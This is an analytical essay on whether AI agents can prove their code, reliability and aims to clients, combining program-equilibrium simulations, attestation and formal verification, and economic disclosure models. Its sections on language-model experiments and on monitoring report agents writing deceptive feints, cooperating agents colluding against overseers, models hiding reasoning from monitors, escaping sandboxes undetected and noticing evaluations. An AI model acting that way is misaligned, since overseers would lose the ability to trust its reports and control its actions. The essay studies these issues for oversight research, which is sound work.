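Critch and colleagues leave open when a population with some DupocBots evolves into one where every agent rewards readable cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues give a small-scale answer using simulations. They set how much programs can learn about each other, so the simulations test the effects of transparency but not whether agents would choose to be transparent. The language-model experiments below have the same limitation. Critch and colleagues mention a 2010 theoretical model by Kalai and colleagues that does let designers choose whether their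 agents are open-source.

Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, and worked out what each does against every other. Under full transparency, the game has equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot at least one time in nine, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria.

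The researchers used replicator dynamics, in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common, to see which equilibrium a population would reach. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was the only survivor in some, but in most it coexisted with the unconditional cooperator and with a program that cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. These survivors all earn the same against one another. However, defectors can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, while none of the eight programs earns more against a population of DupocBots than DupocBot itself does.

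The researchers then varied transparency. Each program now received only a signal giving the probability that its opponent was each of the eight programs. It cooperated if the programs it would have cooperated with under full information had a combined probability above a threshold, called caution. Transparency was the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, and the researchers raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

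Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the switch to cooperation came at transparency 0.14, or at 0.07 when the signals were based on code similarity. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when transparency was complete. Below the switch, populations settled on defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled.

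If real populations behaved like this, a small increase in general openness would usually have no effect, but occasionally it would switch the whole population to cooperation. That switch might not be welcome, since Duclaux and colleagues' main concern is that the cooperating agents might be colluding against their overseers. The exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight, because they depend on the eight programs chosen and on a convention for a few matchups whose outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single switching point.

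### Programs and strategies that language models handle

Real agents are more likely to read each other with a language model than with a proof search. Besides their code-reading test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and for a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. Two Kimi-K2 agents wrote and revised their programs over ten rounds of submissions, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Each program received the opponent's current code as input, and each agent could read the opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

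Openness didn't stop attempts at deception. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to make much use of feints, programs designed mainly to mislead the opponent. But they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Under replicator dynamics, the Prisoner's Dilemma had stable populations of both non-deceptive and deceptive agents, while plain score-maximisers took over in the coin game. These results are less encouraging than those of the eight-program simulations, but probably more realistic, since these agents could write any code they liked.

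The programs also used their opponents' code most in the first submission and far less afterwards, while the agents kept adapting to what their opponents had done. This suggests that the pressure to become inspectable is strongest in first or one-off encounters, because a track record can later replace inspection.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in plain language instead of code. Nine strategies, totalling about 500 words, played a game in which one side (the dictator) has 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps everything. Every pair met in both roles. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the dictator's required. Two other models agreed with 97.5% and 96.3% of its 81 decisions.

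The most successful strategy, Mirror, shares with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share with it. It scored 59.1 in total, against 48.1 for a strategy that always shares and 40.4 for one that always takes. Every strategy except the unconditional sharer took from the unconditional taker. When two strategies like Mirror meet, their rules allow them either to both share or to both take. DupocBot needs Löb's theorem to resolve this circularity, but here the judging model chose sharing, apparently because it treated reciprocity as cooperative in spirit.

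Glass also calculates how much a player loses by being misread. Each player's score is the logarithm of one plus the amount it receives, so extra units are worth less to a player who already has many. A dictator loses about 0.68 points by sharing and gains about 3.43 when it is shared with. A strategy that another dictator wrongly classes as selfish therefore loses roughly five times as much as it would by mistakenly sharing. This makes writing a strategy that others can easily interpret more important than fine-tuning when to share.

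Even a correct reading doesn't guarantee cooperation. One of the nine strategies takes from anyone who is generous to takers, so that taking stays unprofitable. Another takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Both cooperate conditionally and each can read the other perfectly, yet they take from each other because their rules for treating a third party conflict. An agent that opens its program to inspection may therefore find that some demanding readers object to what they see.

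The documents in this game are hard evidence because the judging model carries out whatever the text contains. A real agent's written policy is cheap talk unless an inspection shows that the agent actually runs it. Glass notes that, outside the game, the equivalent of reading the document would be an investigation using behavioural tests, simulation and study of the model's internals, and that the system may be optimising for how it appears in those tests.

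## Agents that may be unable to prove what they are

Unraveling requires agents that have proof about themselves and observers who know the agents have it. An AI agent's owner can give a client copies of its code and weights, but the client also has to establish that the agent doing the job runs on them, and work out what they will make it do. In late 2026, owners can prove reasonably well which code and weights an agent is running. They can also prove what ordinary software will do, but mostly not what a neural network will do.

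### Proving which program runs

If the summariser's owner sent the planner the summariser's source code, that wouldn't prove the same code will do the work. The owner could run an altered version, or run the same code with a cheaper model.

One remedy is attested hardware. As software loads, the processor computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software) and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The planner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for the code it has read. The fingerprint can also cover the model's weights, so the planner can confirm without seeing them that they are, for instance, the same weights an outside evaluator tested last month.

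Attestation's weak point is that the machine is often in the physical possession of its owner, who may have something to hide. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used less than $1,000 of equipment to spy on the traffic between a processor and its memory and extract signing keys. Someone with such a key can sign the fingerprint of software that the machine isn't running. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the machine belongs to a cloud company with no stake in the deal.

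The alternative is a cryptographic proof of computation. The owner publishes a fingerprint of the weights in advance and attaches to each answer a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it from the client's input. The planner can check the proof on any computer, again without seeing the weights. Producing the proof is slow and expensive. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Later systems are faster, but proofs are probably still too expensive for a routine job like summarising clauses. An owner could reduce the expense by proving only a few answers, which the planner picks at random after delivery.

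Both methods identify the agent without assessing it. An owner can attest to an unreliable model as easily as to a reliable one.

### Machine-checked proofs about ordinary software

Formal verification can establish what a program will do. Engineers write a precise statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and then prove that the program meets it for every input. A computer checks each step of the proof. This used to be rare because it took so much expert labour. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), the specification alone took years of work for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines.

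AI has cut the cost of formal software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 specified entry points and inputs under 64 MB, within a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system.

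*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) presents proofs of more ambitious properties of the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The team's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. A sceptical reader has to examine only those 26,000 lines, because the proof checker verifies the rest.

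All these proofs concern the compiled program, the file the processor executes, rather than the source code people write. The main reason, according to Leip (2026) in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, is that a proof about the compiled file holds even if the compiler has bugs. For an AI agent, a further advantage is that attested hardware can report the fingerprint of that same file, so the client knows the proof applies to what is running. Anthropic's proofs assume a RISC-V processor, while Leip's project targets x86 chips, which are much more common.

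Such proofs also save work for a demanding reader such as DupocBot, which can check a proof of cooperation attached by the counterpart's owner instead of searching for one.

The owner could still mislead people by choosing what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus stress that a checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions. The formal model may not match the code. When researchers asked Claude for a specification of Etcd, a real database system, it returned essentially a published description of the general algorithm, which had little to do with Etcd itself. The theorem may also not mean what it seems to. An AI tool was asked to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. The false claim then became provable, because no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5 and anything follows from an impossible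 assumption.

Tolmach and Klaus describe these as failures of tools, but an owner who writes both the specification and the proof could cause the same failures on purpose. A client should therefore supply its own specification, or at least read the owner's closely.

Proof works for the code around a model but not for the model itself. Nobody can yet write down "summarises liability clauses correctly" in a form that a proof could use. But an owner can prove that the surrounding code has some property whatever the model outputs, for example that the agent never pays out more than $100, or never sends a client's file to an address outside a fixed list. The planner can rely on such a proof without understanding the model.

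### Weights, written reasoning and tests

Whether the summaries are good, and whether the agent has aims its client would object to, depends mostly on the model. Interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by studying the model's weights and internal activity. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

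Access to a model helps auditors catch problems, but an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that there was nothing to find. An innocent agent would need that proof, so it may gain little by opening its weights.

Written reasoning is easier to read, but it's becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

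According to a Chinese news report on these tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of such control as a safeguard.

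A reasoning record is hard evidence of good intentions only if a model with bad ones couldn't have produced it. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less a clean record proves. In the AISI tests, models were explicitly told to omit things, so the results show what models can do rather than how often they do it unprompted. But the ability alone is a problem for a client deciding how much to trust a record.

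Logs of an agent's actions have a similar weakness. Researchers told models to break out of the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

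Lastly, a client could test a copy of the agent, but this works only if the agent can't tell the test from a real job. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That doesn't mean it knew, but it makes it hard to assume that an agent can't tell the difference.

These problems will probably spread to more models. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and examined five sources of information about AI systems, including behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

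### When observers can't tell whether proof exists

Some agents can therefore prove what clients want to know and others can't, and a client often doesn't know which kind it is dealing with. Economists have a standard model of this situation, which *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) traces to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988). Their work concerns company managers who may or may not have received news, and investors who can't tell whether a silent manager has none or is hiding it.

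In the registry of agents with reliability 1 to 5, suppose that only half the agents of each type can prove their reliability. If all agents are silent, clients expect a reliability of 3, so types 4 and 5 disclose when they can. The other half of types 4 and 5 stay in the silent pool and keep its average at about 2.63. Type 3 agents then gain by disclosing when they can, which lowers the average to about 2.57. Type 2 agents would lose by disclosing, so the process stops there. Agents of types 1 and 2 that have evidence stay silent, and clients overrate them because they can't distinguish them from better agents that have no evidence.

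In the general version, agents' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each agent has evidence of its quality with probability p, whatever that quality is, and clients pay what they expect the quality to be. Let t be the quality that clients expect of a silent agent.

1. An agent with evidence discloses if its quality is above t and stays silent if it is below. An agent without evidence has to stay silent.
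2. The silent pool therefore contains a share 1 − p of all agents that lack evidence, with average quality 1/2, and a share pt that are hiding evidence, with average quality t/2.
3. The average quality of the whole pool is ((1 − p)/2 + pt²/2) / (1 − p + pt). In equilibrium clients are right on average, so this must equal t.
4. Rearranging gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The only positive solution is t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p.

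Only one solution is positive, so there is only one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, clients are as sceptical as they can reasonably be. At p = 0.5, t is 0.41. If the agents with evidence used a cutoff of 0.2 or 0.6 instead, the silent pool would average about 0.43 either way, and no other cutoff would bring the average below 0.41. Clients would like to assume the worst of a silent agent, but they can't reasonably do so because some silent agents really have no evidence.

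| Share of agents with evidence (p) | Quality expected of a silent agent (t) | Share of agents that stay silent | Share of silent agents that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As inspection tools spread, "I have no way to show you" becomes a weaker excuse, but only slowly. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the number of agents without evidence by a factor of ten, but the quality expected of a silent agent falls by a factor of less than three. This is because the agents without evidence are still of average quality, and as t falls, fewer poor agents stay silent alongside them. Even a small number of agents without evidence can therefore keep up the average quality of the silent group.

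If an agent could prove it had no evidence, clients would stop grouping it with agents that hide theirs. They would value it at 0.5, about twice what they assign to a silent agent when p = 0.9. But inability is hard to prove because it is easy to fake. Some evidence of it exists, such as a contract showing that the owner rents the model and has no access to the weights. Honest agents without such evidence are valued the same as agents that are hiding something.

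The model assumes that inspection is exact. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) studies observers who see only a noisy version of what a firm discloses. When the only obstacle to disclosure is uncertainty about who has evidence, the paper finds that there is still a single equilibrium and that more noise leads to more disclosure. A firm at the cutoff benefits from noise because investors can't fully distinguish it from the better firms that also disclose. Similarly, a mediocre agent might accept a rough audit but refuse a precise one. More agents would then be open to inspection, but clients would learn less from each.

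This model also assumes that whether an agent has evidence is unrelated to its quality. With real inspection tools, the two are related. If the most capable agents are the hardest to read, then being unreadable is a sign of capability, even if nobody hides anything on purpose. Suppose half of all agents have some dangerous ability, and that 30% of these are unreadable, compared with 10% of the rest. An inspector facing an unreadable agent should then put the chance that it has the ability at 75%.

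The value of p also differs between parts of an AI agent. For the ordinary software around a model, p is probably rising quickly, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce. For the model's aims, p is low, and the AISI findings suggest that it may be falling. A client can therefore reasonably be suspicious of an owner who won't prove a spending limit, but infer little from the owner's failure to prove that its model has no hidden aims.

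### Choosing not to know

So far, it has been a matter of chance which agents have evidence. But an owner may prefer to have no evidence, and the simplest way to avoid having any is not to test the agent.

If testing is free and secret, owners can't credibly claim that they haven't tested their agents. Suppose that owners start out not knowing their agents' quality, which is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that they can prove the result of a test. If clients believed that nobody tested, they would pay 0.5 for a silent agent. An owner could then test in secret, disclose a result above 0.5, and otherwise claim never to have tested. The owner would earn 0.75 on average when the result was above 0.5 and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.625 overall. Every owner would therefore test, clients would stop believing claims of ignorance, and unraveling would be complete.

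Matthews and Postlewaite made this argument in 1985, in a study of sellers who can test their products. They also found that a law requiring sellers to publish any test results can discourage testing. An owner who tests under such a law can't hide a bad result, so it expects to earn 0.5 whether or not it tests, and even a small cost of testing will deter it.

If testing is costly and no such law exists, owners may end up worse off than if testing had been impossible. At a cost of 0.05, an owner who tests secretly while clients believe that nobody tests earns 0.575 on average, compared with 0.5 without testing. All owners therefore test, and their average earnings after the cost fall to 0.45. At a cost of 0.2, there are two stable outcomes. If nobody tests, each owner earns 0.5, and an owner who tested alone would average only 0.425. If everyone tests, owners average 0.3, but one who stopped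 testing and stayed silent would earn nothing, so they all continue. Steven Shavell (1994) analysed sellers who face different costs of learning about their goods. Some stay ignorant, so sellers with bad news can hide among them, as in Dye's model. He concluded that sellers spend too much on learning about their goods when they are allowed to withhold bad news.

Real developers can choose which test to run as well as whether to test. In Escudé's model, an informed party secretly chooses what to learn and then decides what to report. If it can prove sufficiently good news, it ends up revealing everything it has learned and influences the other side only by choosing what not to learn.

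A developer can get its agent hired more often by using a laxer test. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of being good, and a client will hire it only if the client thinks that chance is at least 50%. If a test perfectly separates good agents from bad ones, the client hires 40% of the time. If all good agents and two thirds of bad ones pass a laxer test, 80% of agents pass and half of those are good. The developer can truthfully prove these pass rates to the client, and its agent is hired twice as often.

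The client could respond by being stricter about what counts as proof. Escudé shows that the client does best by giving credit only for conclusive evidence that the agent is good and treating everything else as mere talk. Passing the lax test then gets the developer no credit, so the developer runs the perfect one. This may be an argument for marketplaces to recognise only demanding audits, but it assumes that a conclusive audit exists, and there is none for a model's aims.

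### When observers can see the choice

What clients should infer from a visible decision not to test depends on what the owner knew when it made the decision.

An owner that publicly declines a test before learning anything about its agent reveals nothing about the agent's quality. Clients still expect 0.5, and the owner saves the cost of the test. In the example where everyone tested at a cost of 0.05, any owner that could show it hadn't tested would be better off. A credible register of the tests each agent has undergone would therefore help owners that haven't tested, by letting them prove it.

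The situation is different when an owner already knows how its agent has performed. If a company deletes its agent's error logs after a year of operation, clients can reason that a company with an excellent record would have kept them. Deleting the logs then amounts to refusing to disclose them, and the usual unraveling argument applies.

Letting the client see which test the developer chooses may change nothing. In the hiring example, a client that saw the developer choose the lax test would still have no better option than hiring the agents that pass, so the developer would choose the same test.

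All of this concerns hidden types. An agent that is visibly unable to disclose gets no such protection when the hidden thing is its program, because an owner that has made its program unreadable is free to defect, whatever it knew when it did so.

### Unreadable successors

A developer can replace an agent with a successor that nobody can read, rather than refuse inspection. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The essay also reports that OpenAI is investing in several alternatives but has no promising one yet.

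Whether clients should hold this against a developer depends on how much choice the developer had. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied what makes OpenAI's models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. They measured how well the models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. The first ability improved with some changes in architecture and as the underlying model got better at predicting text. The second can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that other models produced. Wang and colleagues say both measures are imperfect proxies, but the results indicate that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

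On this evidence, models become unreadable largely as a side effect of becoming more capable, so unreadability is a weak sign that the developer has something to hide. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, even raises the possibility that models are getting safer while getting harder to monitor.

Even when unreadable reasoning is a side effect of training, it can be avoidable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its own output. It improved readability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less readable, for example through compression or through training that taught the model to evade a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without such damage.

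If this method works for the largest models, developers will have a weaker excuse for a model that is hard to read, because they could have used it. Clients could then treat a developer that skipped the extra training much like one that refuses inspection. A developer might reply that the training costs money or makes the model worse at its job, but that would explain why it chose not to make the model easier to read, not show that it was unable to. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability shouldn't reduce scrutiny.

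### Inability among more advanced AIs

Agents may still have trouble proving what they are as AIs become more capable. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers AGIs, meaning AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, that might fight because neither side knows how strong or determined the other is. Such systems could, for example, let others inspect copies of themselves, but Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why they might fail to disclose.

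Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine a rival's inner workings or design a successor that is easier to inspect. Until they could, they would be little better than humans at showing what they know. Evidence from 2026 supports part of this worry. AI agents can already produce millions of lines of proof about ordinary software, but their ability to scrutinise another neural network has not kept up.

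Competition could make the delay longer. A system that spends a lot of time and effort designing a more transparent successor may fall behind a rival that spends the time getting stronger. Clifton and colleagues consider this most plausible early in a period when several AI systems are rapidly gaining power. The problem is more serious the more time and effort transparency takes. One additional stage of training would take a developer much less time than a new architecture.

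Computational limits are a more lasting obstacle. A very complex system's willingness to fight may depend on too many things for a short description to capture. The only way to find out might be to run simulations, requiring a lot of computation, of what it would do in different situations. Even then, its rival would have to verify that it had received the system's real private information. Such a system might be willing to be inspected and still be unable to give its rival usable evidence.

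If no system can prove its intentions and all of them know this, an observer learns nothing from an agent's silence. Once some systems can, those that can't begin to look suspicious, and this would happen during exactly the transition that Clifton and colleagues worry about. If computational limits leave even a few systems permanently unable to prove anything, and observers can't identify them, inability will still partly excuse silence. In the uniform example, the share of agents without evidence has to fall to about one in 10,000 before the expected quality of a silent agent drops to 0.01.

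## Agents for which opening is costly

An agent that can prove what it is may still refuse to, because it would lose more by opening than it would gain in reputation. Much of that loss can come from how others use what they learn. The 1986 paper *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines information as proprietary if disclosing it lowers the value of the firm that holds it. An agent's prompts, its security flaws and the negotiating limits its owner has set can all be proprietary in this sense.

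### A fixed cost

In the early 1980s, two economists added a cost of disclosure to the unraveling model. In *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), Jovanovic studied businesses disclosing quality and concluded that they disclose more than is good for society. Robert Verrecchia (1983) modeled managers with news about their company. Suppose, for example, that agents' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that clients pay what they expect the quality to be, and that opening costs every agent the same amount, c.

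1. Agents below some cutoff t stay silent. Their average quality is t/2, so that is what clients pay them.
2. An agent exactly at the cutoff earns t − c if it opens and t/2 if it doesn't.
3. At the cutoff the two are equal, so t = 2c.

If c is 0.1, the lowest fifth of agents stay silent and clients value them at 0.1. An agent of quality 0.15 could prove it, but would be left with only 0.05.

| Cost of opening | Share of agents that stay silent | Quality expected of a silent agent |
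|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

Silence is still bad news at any cost below 0.5, but less so than when opening is free. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, Zhu (2015) explains that traders who hear nothing can't tell whether the news is bad or just not good enough to justify the cost. Zhu adds that the cost may fall over time, which would lower the cutoff. A summariser's prompts are worth less to a competitor a year after they were written, so a summariser that refuses to open today may agree later. If it still refuses once its prompts are no longer worth much to competitors, clients have more reason to think badly of it.

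The cutoff for disclosure also depends on how precise the hidden information is. According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia showed in 1990 that more precise information lowers the cutoff, because withholding it does the firm more harm. An owner that has tested its agent thoroughly should therefore be more willing to open it to inspection than one with only rough figures.

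The silent group exists because agents near the bottom have little to gain from standing out. An agent of quality 0.02 is only 0.01 better than the average of those below it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that this depends on how bad the worst agents can be. One example in the paper uses a Laplace distribution, where quality has no lower limit and extreme cases are more common than under a bell curve. For any cutoff in the lower half of that distribution, the agents below it are on average exactly one unit worse than the agent at the cutoff. If opening costs less than one unit, the agent at the cutoff always gains by opening, so every agent opens. Agents that can move a client's money might have a distribution like this, since a rare failure could be ruinous.

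### Costs that differ between agents

Clients rarely know what opening would cost a particular agent. Suppose it costs half of the agents 0.1 and the other half 0.4, regardless of quality, and clients can't tell which are which.

If clients value a silent agent at s, an agent with cost c stays silent when its quality is below s + c. Setting s equal to the average quality of the silent agents implies that s² equals the average of the squared costs, as long as some agents at each cost level open. Here s is about 0.29, so agents with the low cost open if their quality is at least 0.39, and agents with the high cost open only if it is at least 0.69.

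An agent of quality 0.6 may therefore refuse while an agent of quality 0.4 opens, which can't happen when everyone faces the same cost. About 28% of the silent agents are better than 0.39. If every agent faced the average cost of 0.25, clients would value silence at 0.25 rather than 0.29, and slightly fewer agents would stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues find the same tendency when costs follow a bell curve, if the average cost is small or the uncertainty about it is already large. Their model can treat an agent with no evidence as one with an infinite cost.

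They also estimated the model on 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose whether to forecast their earnings. The estimated costs of disclosure varied widely between cases, with a standard deviation more than twice the average. For some companies the cost was negative, which would explain why many published forecasts contain bad news. On these estimates, investors should expect a silent company's earnings to fall short of analysts' predictions by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. That figure assumes that a company's costs are unrelated to its news. If they are related, the data aren't enough to determine how large the costs are.

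For AI agents they probably are related, because the best agents have the most that is worth copying. Return to the registry with reliability from 1 to 5, and suppose that opening is free for every type except 5, which would lose 3 to imitators. There are now two equilibria:

- Clients value silence at 1, and every type from 2 upwards opens. Type 5 is left with 2, which is still better than 1.
- Clients value silence at about 2.67, and types 1, 2 and 5 stay silent. Their average reliability is indeed 2.67. Types 3 and 4 open because they earn more that way, while type 5 would be left with only 2.

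In the second equilibrium, an agent that refuses to open is either one of the two worst in the registry or the best one, and the client cannot tell which.

Under Bertomeu and colleagues' general rule, full disclosure is an equilibrium only if no agent's disclosure cost exceeds the gap between its quality and the worst possible quality. Type 5 meets this condition because it is 4 better than the worst type and loses 3 by opening. With a fixed cost of 0.1 and quality from 0 to 1, agents below 0.1 don't meet it, so some agents will stay silent. In theory these agents could still reveal their quality by burning money. An agent of quality 0.05 could publicly spend exactly 0.05 on an audit too shallow to prove anything, and clients who understood the convention would value the agent at 0.05. Nobody would gain by copying it, but the agent would be left with nothing, and Bertomeu and colleagues doubt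 that firms would settle on this arrangement.

There is an argument that markets are more likely to settle on an equilibrium with some silence, even when full disclosure is also an equilibrium. Suppose that clients in the registry value silent agents at 1, and a silent agent proposes that they value agents like it at 2.67 instead. Types 1, 2 and 5 would gain from the change, and their average is 2.67, so the proposal would be accurate if clients accepted it. Game theorists call an equilibrium "neologism-proof" if no such proposal can upset it. When there are several equilibria, only the one in which clients value silent agents most highly can pass this test. The argument assumes that agents can put the proposal to clients and that clients take it seriously.

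Several equilibria can exist even when all agents face the same cost. In another of Bertomeu and colleagues' examples, a third of firms have values clustered around 2.7 and the rest around 7.4, and disclosure costs 3. A typical firm in the better group is therefore left with 4.4 if it discloses. Nearly all the better firms disclose if investors value a silent firm at 2.9, and nearly all stay silent if investors value a silent firm at 5.8. Both outcomes are equilibria.

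### Rough inspections

Suppose now that 30% of inspections are inconclusive, so the client learns only that the agent agreed to be inspected. The rest still reveal the agent's exact quality. Opening costs 0.1, and quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1.

The lowest fifth of agents would refuse if inspection were exact, but here, where it can be inconclusive, even the worst agent opens. If everyone opens, clients value an agent with an inconclusive result at 0.5, so an agent of quality 0 expects 0.15 and keeps 0.05 after the cost of opening. If it refused, clients would correctly take it for the worst and pay nothing. No group of low-quality agents would all stay silent either, because the best member of the group would do better by opening.

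In their paper on noisy disclosure, Bertomeu and colleagues find the same effect when quality follows a bell curve and observers see it with random error. If the cost and the typical error both equal one standard deviation of quality, the only equilibrium is for everyone to disclose. If the inspection reveals nothing beyond the agent's consent, everyone opens at any cost below about 1.6 standard deviations, and clients learn nothing because everyone has consented.

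At higher costs there are two equilibria. The agent at the cutoff must gain exactly what opening costs. Its gain is large when the cutoff is very low, because silence then marks an agent as terrible, and when the cutoff is very high, because opening then marks an agent as excellent. The gain is smaller in between, so two cutoffs fit the same cost.

At the high cutoff, a rise in the cost makes fewer agents open. At the low cutoff, it makes more agents open, because observers must think even worse of silent agents before the marginal agent will open. This may help explain why studies of companies have found no consistent link between measures of the cost and how often companies disclose. If quality has a lower limit, observers' opinion of silent agents can fall only so far, so this effect eventually stops. If quality also has an upper limit, no agent opens once the cost is high enough.

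Agents may therefore open even when it is very costly, because refusal has become so damaging, so a client can't infer that opening is easy from seeing most agents do it. Bertomeu and colleagues also consider a single certifier that sets its own fee. Even in the equilibrium that costs firms least, a certificate can be expensive and widely bought if its error exceeds about 0.37 standard deviations of quality. They suggest that environmental and social ratings of companies work this way. If audits of AI agents did too, having a certificate would reveal little about an agent, but lacking one would be strong evidence of low quality.

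### When inspection exposes a weak point

The models above take the cost of opening as given. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt a model of war by Slantchev and Tarar to describe a case in which the cost depends on what the inspector does next. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. The first proposes a split, and the second accepts or fights. Only the second country knows whether its army is weak or strong.

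DiGiovanni and Clifton use symbols, but the logic is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the second country wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.2 to a weak country and 0.6 to a strong one, so the proposer has two sensible offers.

| Offer to the second country | Weak country | Strong country | What the proposer gets |
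|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Accepts | Fights | 0.8 against a weak country, 0.2 against a strong one |
| 0.6 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.4 |

If the probability that the second country is strong is q, the low offer gives the proposer 0.8 − 0.6q on average. When q is below two thirds, this is more than 0.4, so the proposer offers 0.2, and a strong country goes to war for an expected 0.6. Both sides would have preferred a settlement that gave the strong country, for example, 0.7 and the proposer 0.3 instead of 0.2.

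Inspection would let the second country prove its strength and receive an offer of 0.6, which would prevent war, but inspectors who come to assess the army will also learn which of two places contains the country's weak point. An attacker that doesn't know the location will leave the weak point alone, because a wrong guess loses more than a right one gains. If the attack that follows inspection takes 0.3 from the second country, a strong country that opens is left with 0.3 of the 0.6 it was offered. It refuses inspection because it expects twice as much from fighting.

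Scepticism doesn't make strong countries accept inspection. In the registry, clients could force good agents to open by assuming the worst about silent ones, because a silent agent had to accept whatever clients would pay. But a strong country that the proposer takes for weak can reject the offer and fight, which is worth 0.6 to it whatever the proposer believes. A weak country also refuses inspection, because it would expose the country's weak point without improving its offer. Since both types refuse, the proposer learns nothing from a refusal and should still think that the other side is strong with probability q. It learns more if the country rejects the offer of 0.2, but that rejection starts a war.

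A proposer that reads too much into the refusal can end up worse off. Suppose that q is 0.8. If the proposer ignores the refusal, it offers 0.6 and there is peace. If it treats the refusal as proof of weakness, it offers 0.2, which leads to war four times out of five and lowers its average payoff from 0.4 to 0.32.

Any loss from exposure, however small, is enough to make a strong country refuse to open, so the weak point doesn't have to be worth 0.3. A strong country that opens is offered exactly 0.6, its expected payoff from war, because the proposer keeps everything that peace saves. If the two sides instead shared the saving of 0.2 equally, a country with proven strength would get 0.7, and it would open rather than fight as long as it lost less than 0.1 from exposure.

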